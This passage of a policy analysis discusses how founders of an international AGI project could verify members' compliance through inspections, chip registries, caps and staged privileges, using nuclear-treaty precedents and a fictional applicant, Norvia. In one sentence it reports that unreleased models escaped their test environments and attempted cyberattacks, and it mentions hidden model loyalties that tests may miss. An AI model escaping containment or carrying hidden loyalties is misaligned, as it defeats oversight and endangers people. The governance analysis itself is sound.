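Entrants would depend on the founders' honesty too. Under Forethought's plan, states in good standing would receive a share of the project's profits and a promise that its AI would not violate their sovereignty. The draft treaty also calls for limits to prevent the models from being loyal to any one country or person. A state that had closed its own frontier programme would want to know whether the founders were keeping these promises.

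The founders could choose one of three designs.

| Design | What founders learn about entrants | What entrants learn about founders | What entrants learn about one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of entrants only | Their chips, sites, workloads and security | What the founders choose to publish | The founders' verdicts |
| Equal inspections | The same | The same, including the project's training schedule and weak points | The same |
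| Founders' checks that grow | The same | At first, yes-or-no answers about particular promises; later, the evidence behind them | The inspectors' verdicts |

Forethought's draft would hold the founders to the same training limit as other members, but the founders would control enforcement. Enforcing the project's agreements takes two-thirds of the votes, and the founders together would hold 67%, enough to outvote all the entrants. The United States could also use its veto to block enforcement against itself.

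### What founders would risk

Founding members have more to hide than applicants do, because an inspector in the project's data centre would be near the most valuable model in the world, while one in an applicant's data centre might get close to an ordinary model.

A state that joins by placing its chips in custody has good reason to check the founding members, just as a depositor has good reason to ask whether a bank is sound. This weakens the argument that only entrants should be checked because, like borrowers applying for a loan, they are the ones asking for something.

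A leader may also gain little by revealing its position. If inspections showed a small lead, a rival might decide that a secret programme was worth the risk, and if they showed a large one, the rival might turn to theft or sabotage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote MIRI's draft agreement between the United States and China, acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and that verification could leak sensitive information.

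These are good reasons to limit access to the project's own data centres, but they are much weaker for the rest of a founder's territory. Companies outside the project have commercial secrets whether they are in the United States or an applicant state. Since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, entrants would have at least as much reason to worry about a secret run there as founders would about one in a typical applicant state. Founders could reasonably declare their other chips on the same terms as everyone else and negotiate narrower checks for the project.

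### Unequal inspections under the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar division. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but exempts the five recognised weapon states from this requirement. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) explains that the five volunteered some of their non-military facilities to ease concerns that the treaty was discriminatory. When President Johnson announced the American offer in 1967, he said the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards it would refuse itself. But the offer excluded anything of direct importance to national security, which other countries had most reason to worry about.

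In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 38 facilities under safeguards in Ukraine, three in the United Kingdom and one in the United States (IAEA, 2020). The United States had more nuclear power reactors than any other country. NEI Magazine reports that the agency's 2024 conclusion about the nuclear-weapon states covered only material in "selected facilities". Those states' agreements also let them withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it carries out in those states.

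The inspections that nuclear-weapon states accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty reveal almost nothing about their military programmes, so they seem to serve mainly to make the treaty look fairer. Even so, nearly every country has joined. India, the best-known exception, called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and built nuclear weapons. An AGI project with unequal inspections could therefore probably attract many entrants, but it might lose a few very important ones.

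### Equal inspections under New START

New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave both countries the same inspection rights. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that, as of October 2012, the United States had made 14 of its 18 inspections that year and Russia 12. The two countries also exchanged flight data from up to five missile launches a year "on a parity basis", according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

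Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other had a significant ability to uncover discrepancies (reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*). Each country was limiting its weapons because the other was doing so, and each needed its own evidence that the other was complying.

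Equal rights under New START did not protect the treaty from politics. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) notes that the treaty could last at most 15 years. The treaty expired in February 2026.

New START's inspections would also be hard to copy with many members. If 40 entrants could each inspect the project 18 times a year, the project would have to host 720 visits, about two a day. If each country's team had a 2% chance of including a successful spy, there would be a 55% chance that at least one team did. A single inspectorate acting for all the entrants could make 18 visits in total, and far fewer people would see anything secret.

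### When one founder acts alone

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). US official Jacob Helberg later defended the "brief curbs on foreign access" as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026).

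The order lasted 19 days and concerned a private company, but it shows what could happen to an entrant whose main privilege was access to the project's models. Under Forethought's draft, members would vote on when to deploy a model, but that might not stop the American government from using its own law against the company that ran the model, or against the half of the project's computing power on American soil. The founders' kill switches would not help either, because they can turn off a data centre but cannot restore a service.

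The order may also have damaged confidence in American AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* discusses whether Washington could organise a boycott of Chinese models and refers to the "surprise revelation of an effective kill switch for US AI", apparently meaning this order.

Inspections would not have prevented any of this, and the loss of the models was obvious without them. Entrants would need a different protection, such as a working copy of each model in a second founder's data centre. Because a model might turn out to be dangerous, the treaty could still let one founder suspend access in an emergency, but require a vote within a week to continue the suspension.

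### Equipment that both sides can trust

Mutual inspections need instruments that both sides trust. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the United States and Russia never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it. They did monitor each other's missile factories for two decades. American inspectors outside a Russian plant X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah.

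The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centres also lets each side rely on its own computers, so entrants could use the same equipment to monitor the project. If a rerun did not match the record, a neutral third party could use its own computer to examine the discrepancy. The design suits inference better than training, and large parts still need work.

Chinese, American and other researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the methods an AGI project might use, inspectors and outside evaluators seem to belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitoring built into chips or data centres to the third.

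The paper discusses how the two countries could pursue "mutually trusted R&D" on verification, but it does not offer a finished device that both trust. It concludes that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run checks without exposing private data.

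Of the likely applicants, China has the strongest case for equal treatment, and it now has a forum for discussing this with the United States. The two governments recently held what Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) calls their first AI dialogue and made the talks a formal mechanism. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

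### Checks that suit founders

The founders could let entrants check particular promises without opening everything.

| Promise | Possible check | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Sealed chips, electricity meters, inspectors on site | A run outside the project |
| Follow the safety rules | Evaluators whom entrants help to choose | Dangers that nobody knows how to test for |
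| Share profits | A financial audit | Gains that never appear as profit, such as a military advantage |
| Keep models from favouring one country | Joint tests and a review of training records | A hidden loyalty that the tests do not trigger |
| Not use AI against other states | Tamper-evident records of what each model did | A copy running outside the recorded system |

A training pause is one of the easier promises to check. Suppose the project announced a 90-day pause but kept some chips running to serve its customers. At 40% of peak speed, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in that time. If the project left only 20,000 running, entrants would know that those chips could not complete a run of that size, provided the project had not begun one before the pause.

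If the project needed more chips for its customers, entrants would want inspectors on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests having inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres. It compares hiding an unapproved run from them to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison seems fair for a known site, but less so for a founder's other buildings.

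A pause in training would also not stop research, because the project's existing models could keep working on better algorithms throughout the 90 days using only inference. Entrants that wanted assurance about this would need to see what the models were doing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took, and argues that developers need not be the only ones to hold them.

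The project could publish its own safety reports, but the United Nations brief on verification warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a developer's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposes assurance levels to make clear what each audit can and cannot conclude. The lowest, AAL-1, would be the baseline for frontier developers, and AAL-2 would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which would presumably include an AGI project.

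Founders might benefit from these audits too, because entrants could find problems that the project's staff missed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the American lead in AI tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed, and that China has years of experience regulating AI. Smaller entrants would probably have to pool their experts.

### The right to suspend duties

Entrants would also need a remedy if a check went badly, such as a right to suspend some of their own duties when the founders break a promise. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let Iran treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments in whole or in part. Iran relied on this provision when it began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019. In 2021 Iran also cut back inspectors' access, and the IAEA lost track of parts of the nuclear programme.

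An AGI project should let an entrant suspend some duties, such as making payments or sending chips into custody, but not inspections. If an entrant could suspend inspections too, founders would be unable to monitor its chips just when relations were worst, and might assume that it had restarted training.

This right would be most useful to states that supply something the project needs. A small state that stopped its payments would barely affect the founders. Entrants could gain more influence by agreeing in advance to suspend payments together if an independent panel confirmed a breach.

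### Trust or fairness?

One way to tell whether an entrant needs reciprocal checks is to ask whether it would still join if it knew the founders were cheating. If it would, equal treatment is a matter of fairness. If it would keep its own programme instead, it needs evidence that the founders are complying before it can sensibly join.

Suppose that closing its frontier programme would cost a state $100 billion. Membership would be worth $150 billion to it if the founders kept their promises and $20 billion if they did not. With p as the chance that they keep them, joining is worthwhile if:

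150p + 20(1 − p) > 100

The state should therefore join only if p is above about 62%. At a starting estimate of 50%, it would refuse. If a check had a 38% chance of exposing a breach and never gave false alarms, a clean result would, by Bayes' rule, raise p just enough for the state to join. A state with no frontier programme might give up only $10 billion by joining, in which case it would gain even if it was sure the founders would cheat.

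These figures are invented, but they suggest that reciprocity matters for trust mainly when an entrant gives up something large. Wagman similarly argues that restraint is rational for the United States and China only if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The example also suggests that fairly modest checks on the founders could be enough, without the full inspections that entrants accept.

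A state may still refuse to join if it considers the terms unfair. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Equal inspections would not remove China's objection, because it would still have fewer votes and still be behind.

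A design in which checks on the founders increase over time fits these differences best, provided the founders cannot postpone the increases indefinitely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and inspections in the nuclear-weapon states are still voluntary and selective. Forethought's draft allows its permanent arrangements to wait until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then, entrants might have nothing left that the founders want. Entrants would do better to tie each of their concessions to a new check on the founders. For example, they could place their next batch of chips in custody only after inspectors had entered the project's data centres.

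## Which privileges could be granted on the evidence available now?

Founders of an AGI project could grant a state privileges one at a time instead of either admitting it fully or keeping it out. They could start with the privileges that are easiest to take back and ask for stronger evidence before granting each further one.

| Privilege | What founders could take back after a breach | Evidence they would need first | When they could have it |
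|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models through an interface | All further use, within minutes | A declaration that matches makers' sales records; the identity of large users | Now |
| Profit shares | Future payments, and any money still in escrow | The same, with no unresolved finding that year | Now |
| Chip purchases in instalments | Deliveries not yet made | A count of existing chips, a cap on the total, and an inspection after each delivery | Now, if the state imports its chips; not in sight if it makes its own |
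| A model that the project hosts in the state | The copy, if project staff erase it in time | An accredited building and repeated simulated attacks on it | One to three years, for older models |
| Votes | Future votes, but not decisions already made | Equivalent oversight, and checks on what large sites compute | One to three years, if research goes well |
| Model weights | Nothing | Security against the most capable states, and proof that the government itself will not copy the weights | Not in sight |

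The dates are rough judgements, and votes may belong higher up. Under Forethought's draft, the founders hold 67% of the votes, so if 30 entrants shared the rest equally, each would have about 1%. A vote that small is fairly harmless, and founders could grant it early if they withheld secret papers from new members.

### How long the missing tools would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long dozens of verification methods would take to design and introduce. They assumed that governments would want an agreement about as much as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe how ready each method is but don't estimate how many years it would take.

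| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | What 2026 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under 1 year | Workable for new chips, harder for existing ones | Several checks on exported chips that governments could introduce within about a year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | Ready at short notice | More engineering done by AI, so fewer people who would know of a secret run |
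| Remote location checks | 2–4 years | Not rated | Nvidia software that already covers about 100,000 chips |
| Electrical sensors on chips | 1–3 years | Simple devices, unsolved analysis | 97% accuracy on one chip, much worse on unfamiliar work |
| Reruns of declared training | 1–5 years, or up to 6 for a data centre both sides trust | Trusted clusters not yet built | A gateway design that engineers might demonstrate within months |
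| Security processors beside AI chips (FlexHEG) | 2–5 years | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No working prototype that securely counts operations |

Governments have made far less effort than Scher and Thiergart assumed, so it seems safer to count the years in their estimate from when founders begin paying for the work rather than from 2024.

Location checks have become available sooner than the estimate implied, at least for a friendly state that imports its chips and accepts an American company's software. A version that could withstand a hostile state still seems years away. FlexHEG's timeline looks longer than it did in 2024. By the estimate Ansari cites, it could take up to eight years to become widespread, so founders shouldn't count on it for a first round of admissions.

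The UK AI Security Institute's December tests are a reason to distrust the shorter estimates for anything that depends on secure software. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that verification tools that resist highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. Counting chips, inspecting cables and cutting the power are less exposed to that problem.

### How many chips to sell

Chip sales are the most awkward early privilege, because delivered chips stay in the country. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips a state owns is simpler to verify than a rule about how it uses them. Inspectors would have to rule out undeclared chips, but not work out what the declared ones were computing.

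A sensible cap would leave founders time to react to a prohibited run. If they need six months to detect it, agree on a response and carry it out, then:

largest safe stock = training limit ÷ operations one chip can perform in six months

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, performs about 6.3×10^21 operations in six months. The table also shows how far founders would have to lower the cap to keep the same models out of reach if algorithms became six times more efficient each year.

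| Training limit at entry | Largest safe stock at entry | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 158,000 chips | 26,000 | 4,400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 chips | 2,600 | 440 |

Under the higher limit, a state with 50,000 chips would be well within the cap when it joined but over it about eight months later, without buying any more chips.

The state could stay within the cap by slowing the connections between some of its chips, so that those chips were no longer suitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have this ready in one to two years, but warn that progress in training across distant sites may make it ineffective. A cap therefore gives founders perhaps two years, about as long as some of the better tools might take to develop.

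### One applicant, from declaration to dispute

Suppose the project already existed and a fictional country, Norvia, applied in early 2027. Norvia imports all its chips, has 50,000 H100-equivalents at four sites, and accepts Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP.

| Date | Check | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Manufacturers compare Norvia's serial numbers with their sales records | The lists match | Norvian companies and ministries get interface access |
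| March to May 2027 | Inspectors visit all four sites, test 300 random chips and interview staff | Every chip is present | The first 5,000 new chips arrive in June; profit payments go into escrow |
| 15 September 2027 | A foreign distributor opens its books | It sold Norvia 3,000 chips that are not on the list | Inspectors hold the next delivery for 30 days |
| 15 October 2027 | Investigators trace the serial numbers | 2,200 chips are in a neighbouring country; 800 are missing | An independent panel extends the hold by three months |
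| 15 January 2028 | Inspectors finish a recount, more interviews and visits to six suspect addresses | Nothing new | Deliveries resume, and the 800 chips count towards Norvia's cap |
| 1 February 2028 | Inspectors check the cables at all four sites | 30,000 chips can no longer train a large model together | Norvia may apply to host an older model |

Norvia says a cloud company re-exported the chips in 2025 and then went bankrupt. That could be true, and the 2,200 chips next door support it. The random tests in the spring could not have exposed the problem, because inspectors chose the chips from Norvia's own list.

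The gap matters more when the training limit is lower. At 40% of peak speed, 3,000 chips would need about 26 years to perform 10^27 operations, but only about three months to perform 10^25. Under the lower limit, a prohibited run could have ended before the distributor opened its records to inspection.

The missing chips also affect whether Norvia is within the cap. By February 2028 it has 55,000 declared chips, of which 25,000 can still train together. With 3,000 undeclared chips it would be over the cap of about 26,000, and with 800 it is just within it. Founders can assume that the 800 chips are running somewhere and reduce what they allow accordingly, without having to decide whether Norvia lied. MIRI's draft agreement makes the same cautious assumption about broken chips.

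On this timetable, Norvia would not get a hosted model before 2029 and might wait longer for a full vote. The timetable has no date for weights because no check now in development would show that Norvia's government had not kept a copy.

### Who suspends a privilege, and on what proof?

The two-thirds vote in Forethought's draft would be too slow for a delivery due next week. In MIRI's plan, a technical body can change training thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change stands for 30 days unless the executive council objects. An AGI project could similarly let its inspectors suspend privileges for 30 days. A panel without the accused state or its main rivals could extend the suspension, and only expulsion would need a members' vote.

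The standard of proof should depend on what a mistake would cost. Suspension makes sense when:

chance of a breach > cost to an honest state ÷ (cost to an honest state + harm prevented)

At $2 per chip-hour, holding back 5,000 chips for a month would cost an honest Norvia about $7 million. If delivering them to a cheat would do $100 million of harm, founders should hold the delivery once they think the chance of a breach is above about 7%. Taking away all 50,000 of Norvia's original chips, worth $1.5 billion, to prevent the same harm would make sense only if that chance were above 94%. The $100 million figure is invented, but inspectors could reasonably hold a delivery on suspicion and would need near certainty to take away the original chips.

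Chip deliveries, new versions of a hosted model, and any use of the project's models for AI research should stop as soon as inspectors report a serious discrepancy. Norvia should also lose its vote on its own case. Its hospitals and ordinary businesses could keep their interface access, unless the suspected breach involved misuse of the models. Inspections should continue throughout.

If a finding is ambiguous, a standing commission of experts from both sides could first try to clear it up. Baker and colleagues note that such commissions have done this in arms control. Closer inspections might follow, and these are expensive and intrusive for the host state, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

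Baker and colleagues would also let members impose part of a penalty when the evidence remains unclear. Otherwise a state could avoid penalties for several small violations by giving a plausible excuse for each. Five gaps of 800 chips add up to 4,000, so the project should keep a running total rather than close each case separately.

A suspension also needs a time limit. Without one, a founder that disliked Norvia could keep a weak case open for years. If the panel has not confirmed a breach after four months, deliveries and payments should resume automatically, including the money held in escrow. A state that did cheat could start again with interface access, after making a new declaration and accepting a check that would have caught the original breach. It should regain its votes last, since it could otherwise help weaken the checks on itself.

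### Three staged designs

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would eventually require strict limits from every member. It recommends reaching them in phases that include transparency, confidence-building, the development of verification methods and the gradual introduction of commitments. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the chips. As controls built into chips improve, members could use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. An AGI project could copy this approach by giving members more freedom as the tools improve.

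MIRI proposes that the large economies join first and pay most of the early cost of monitoring, when there are few members to share it and many outsiders to watch. Later entrants would get technical help and access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work. This arrangement seems sensible for an AGI project too, because a small country could not afford to search its rivals for hidden data centres.

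Belfield proposes a different order. The proposed International AI Agency would begin with safety evaluations and a network of national AI safety institutes. It would then develop safeguards, start monitoring compliance, and only then try out data centre inspections. The allied AI project would begin with a pilot, increase investment if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and leave agreements with adversaries until last. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

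Belfield leaves inspections too late for admission to an AGI project, although starting with the least contentious steps makes it easier to begin. Physical counts are among the few checks that governments could carry out now, and the early privileges depend on them.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a working schedule. It sorted countries into three tiers, gave eighteen close allies preferential access, and was the first American rule to control exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027, or about twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Countries in the lowest tier, which included China and Russia, could import almost none.

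The doubled allowance rewarded a commitment, but a country's tier depended mainly on its relations with the United States rather than on inspection findings. Ansari argues that American chip controls generally depend on being able to check how buyers use chips and whether they divert them through third countries, but do not provide a way to do so. A cap of 50,000 chips does little to limit a country's total if nobody can tell how many arrived by other routes.

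The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, so there is no evidence of how well the caps would have worked. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping a revised version that gave better terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland, acted more strongly against smuggling to China, and used chips as leverage. The need to revise the list so soon suggests that tiers based on friendship are hard to justify to friendly countries that are left out.

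Rescinding the rule left the legal powers behind it in place. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. An applicant should therefore want its schedule of privileges written into the treaty. If the schedule existed only in one founder's regulations, a new government could abolish it after the applicant had given up its chips.

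### Could trade pressure secure a deal?

All these designs offer states something for joining. Salib and Simon Goldstein, writing in October 2026, add a threat. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want both countries to slow down, and they want the United States to be ready to cut back trade if China will not agree. By then, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, and unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

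The threat works by making it worse to stay out. In the earlier example, a state with a $100 billion programme should join only if it thought the chance of honest founders was above 62%. If staying out would cost it $30 billion through trade restrictions, it should join at any chance above 38%.

Trade pressure can replace some of the trust that a reluctant state lacks, but it provides no evidence of compliance. A state that signs to protect its exports may still want a secret programme, so founders should inspect it at least as closely as one that joins voluntarily. The threat also has to stop when the state complies, or the state has no reason to comply, so the United States needs good verification before it can use trade pressure fairly.

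Trade restrictions can be tightened or relaxed in steps, so they are easier to match to an uncertain finding than expulsion. But they would give China another reason to build its own chip industry, which would make its chips harder to count. The proposal is also aimed at a mutual slowdown. It would probably not persuade China to accept a lower tier in a project that the United States dominates, since that would leave China in second place.

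### Waiting for better tools or admitting states early

Waiting is appealing because a state that enters on weak evidence may be cheating. Its clean inspection result could also make the founders less watchful, and it would keep any chips, money and know-how it had received even if they later expelled it.

Verification gets harder the longer founders wait. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it should aim to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the gains would cancel a hundredfold slowdown in about two and a half years. MIRI likewise warns that its agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments delay, because algorithms and hardware keep improving.

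Better tools might not fix the weakest check either. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on policing monitored sites than on new or hidden chips. Three more years of work on sensors and secure processors could greatly improve the checks on Norvia's declared chips without making a secret building any easier to find.

The right delay also depends on how fast AI improves. According to Gan, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. That would give founders about six years before the pause, in which they could build most of the tools on Scher and Thiergart's list. They may have far less time if Amodei is right that AI began speeding up AI research in the summer of 2026.

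Founders can reduce the dilemma by requiring stronger evidence for some privileges than for others. Even if 15% of the states that passed a weak inspection were cheating, as in the earlier example, that might be acceptable for interface access, and perhaps for small chip deliveries under a cap, but it would be reckless for access to model weights. Inspectors could also practise on early members' data centres and find out how often honest states lose track of chips.

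The chip registry should start before the project does. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. If that stock keeps doubling every nine months, a registry that starts 18 months late will have to cover about 80 million, and many of those chips will already have been resold or moved without a record that inspectors could trust.
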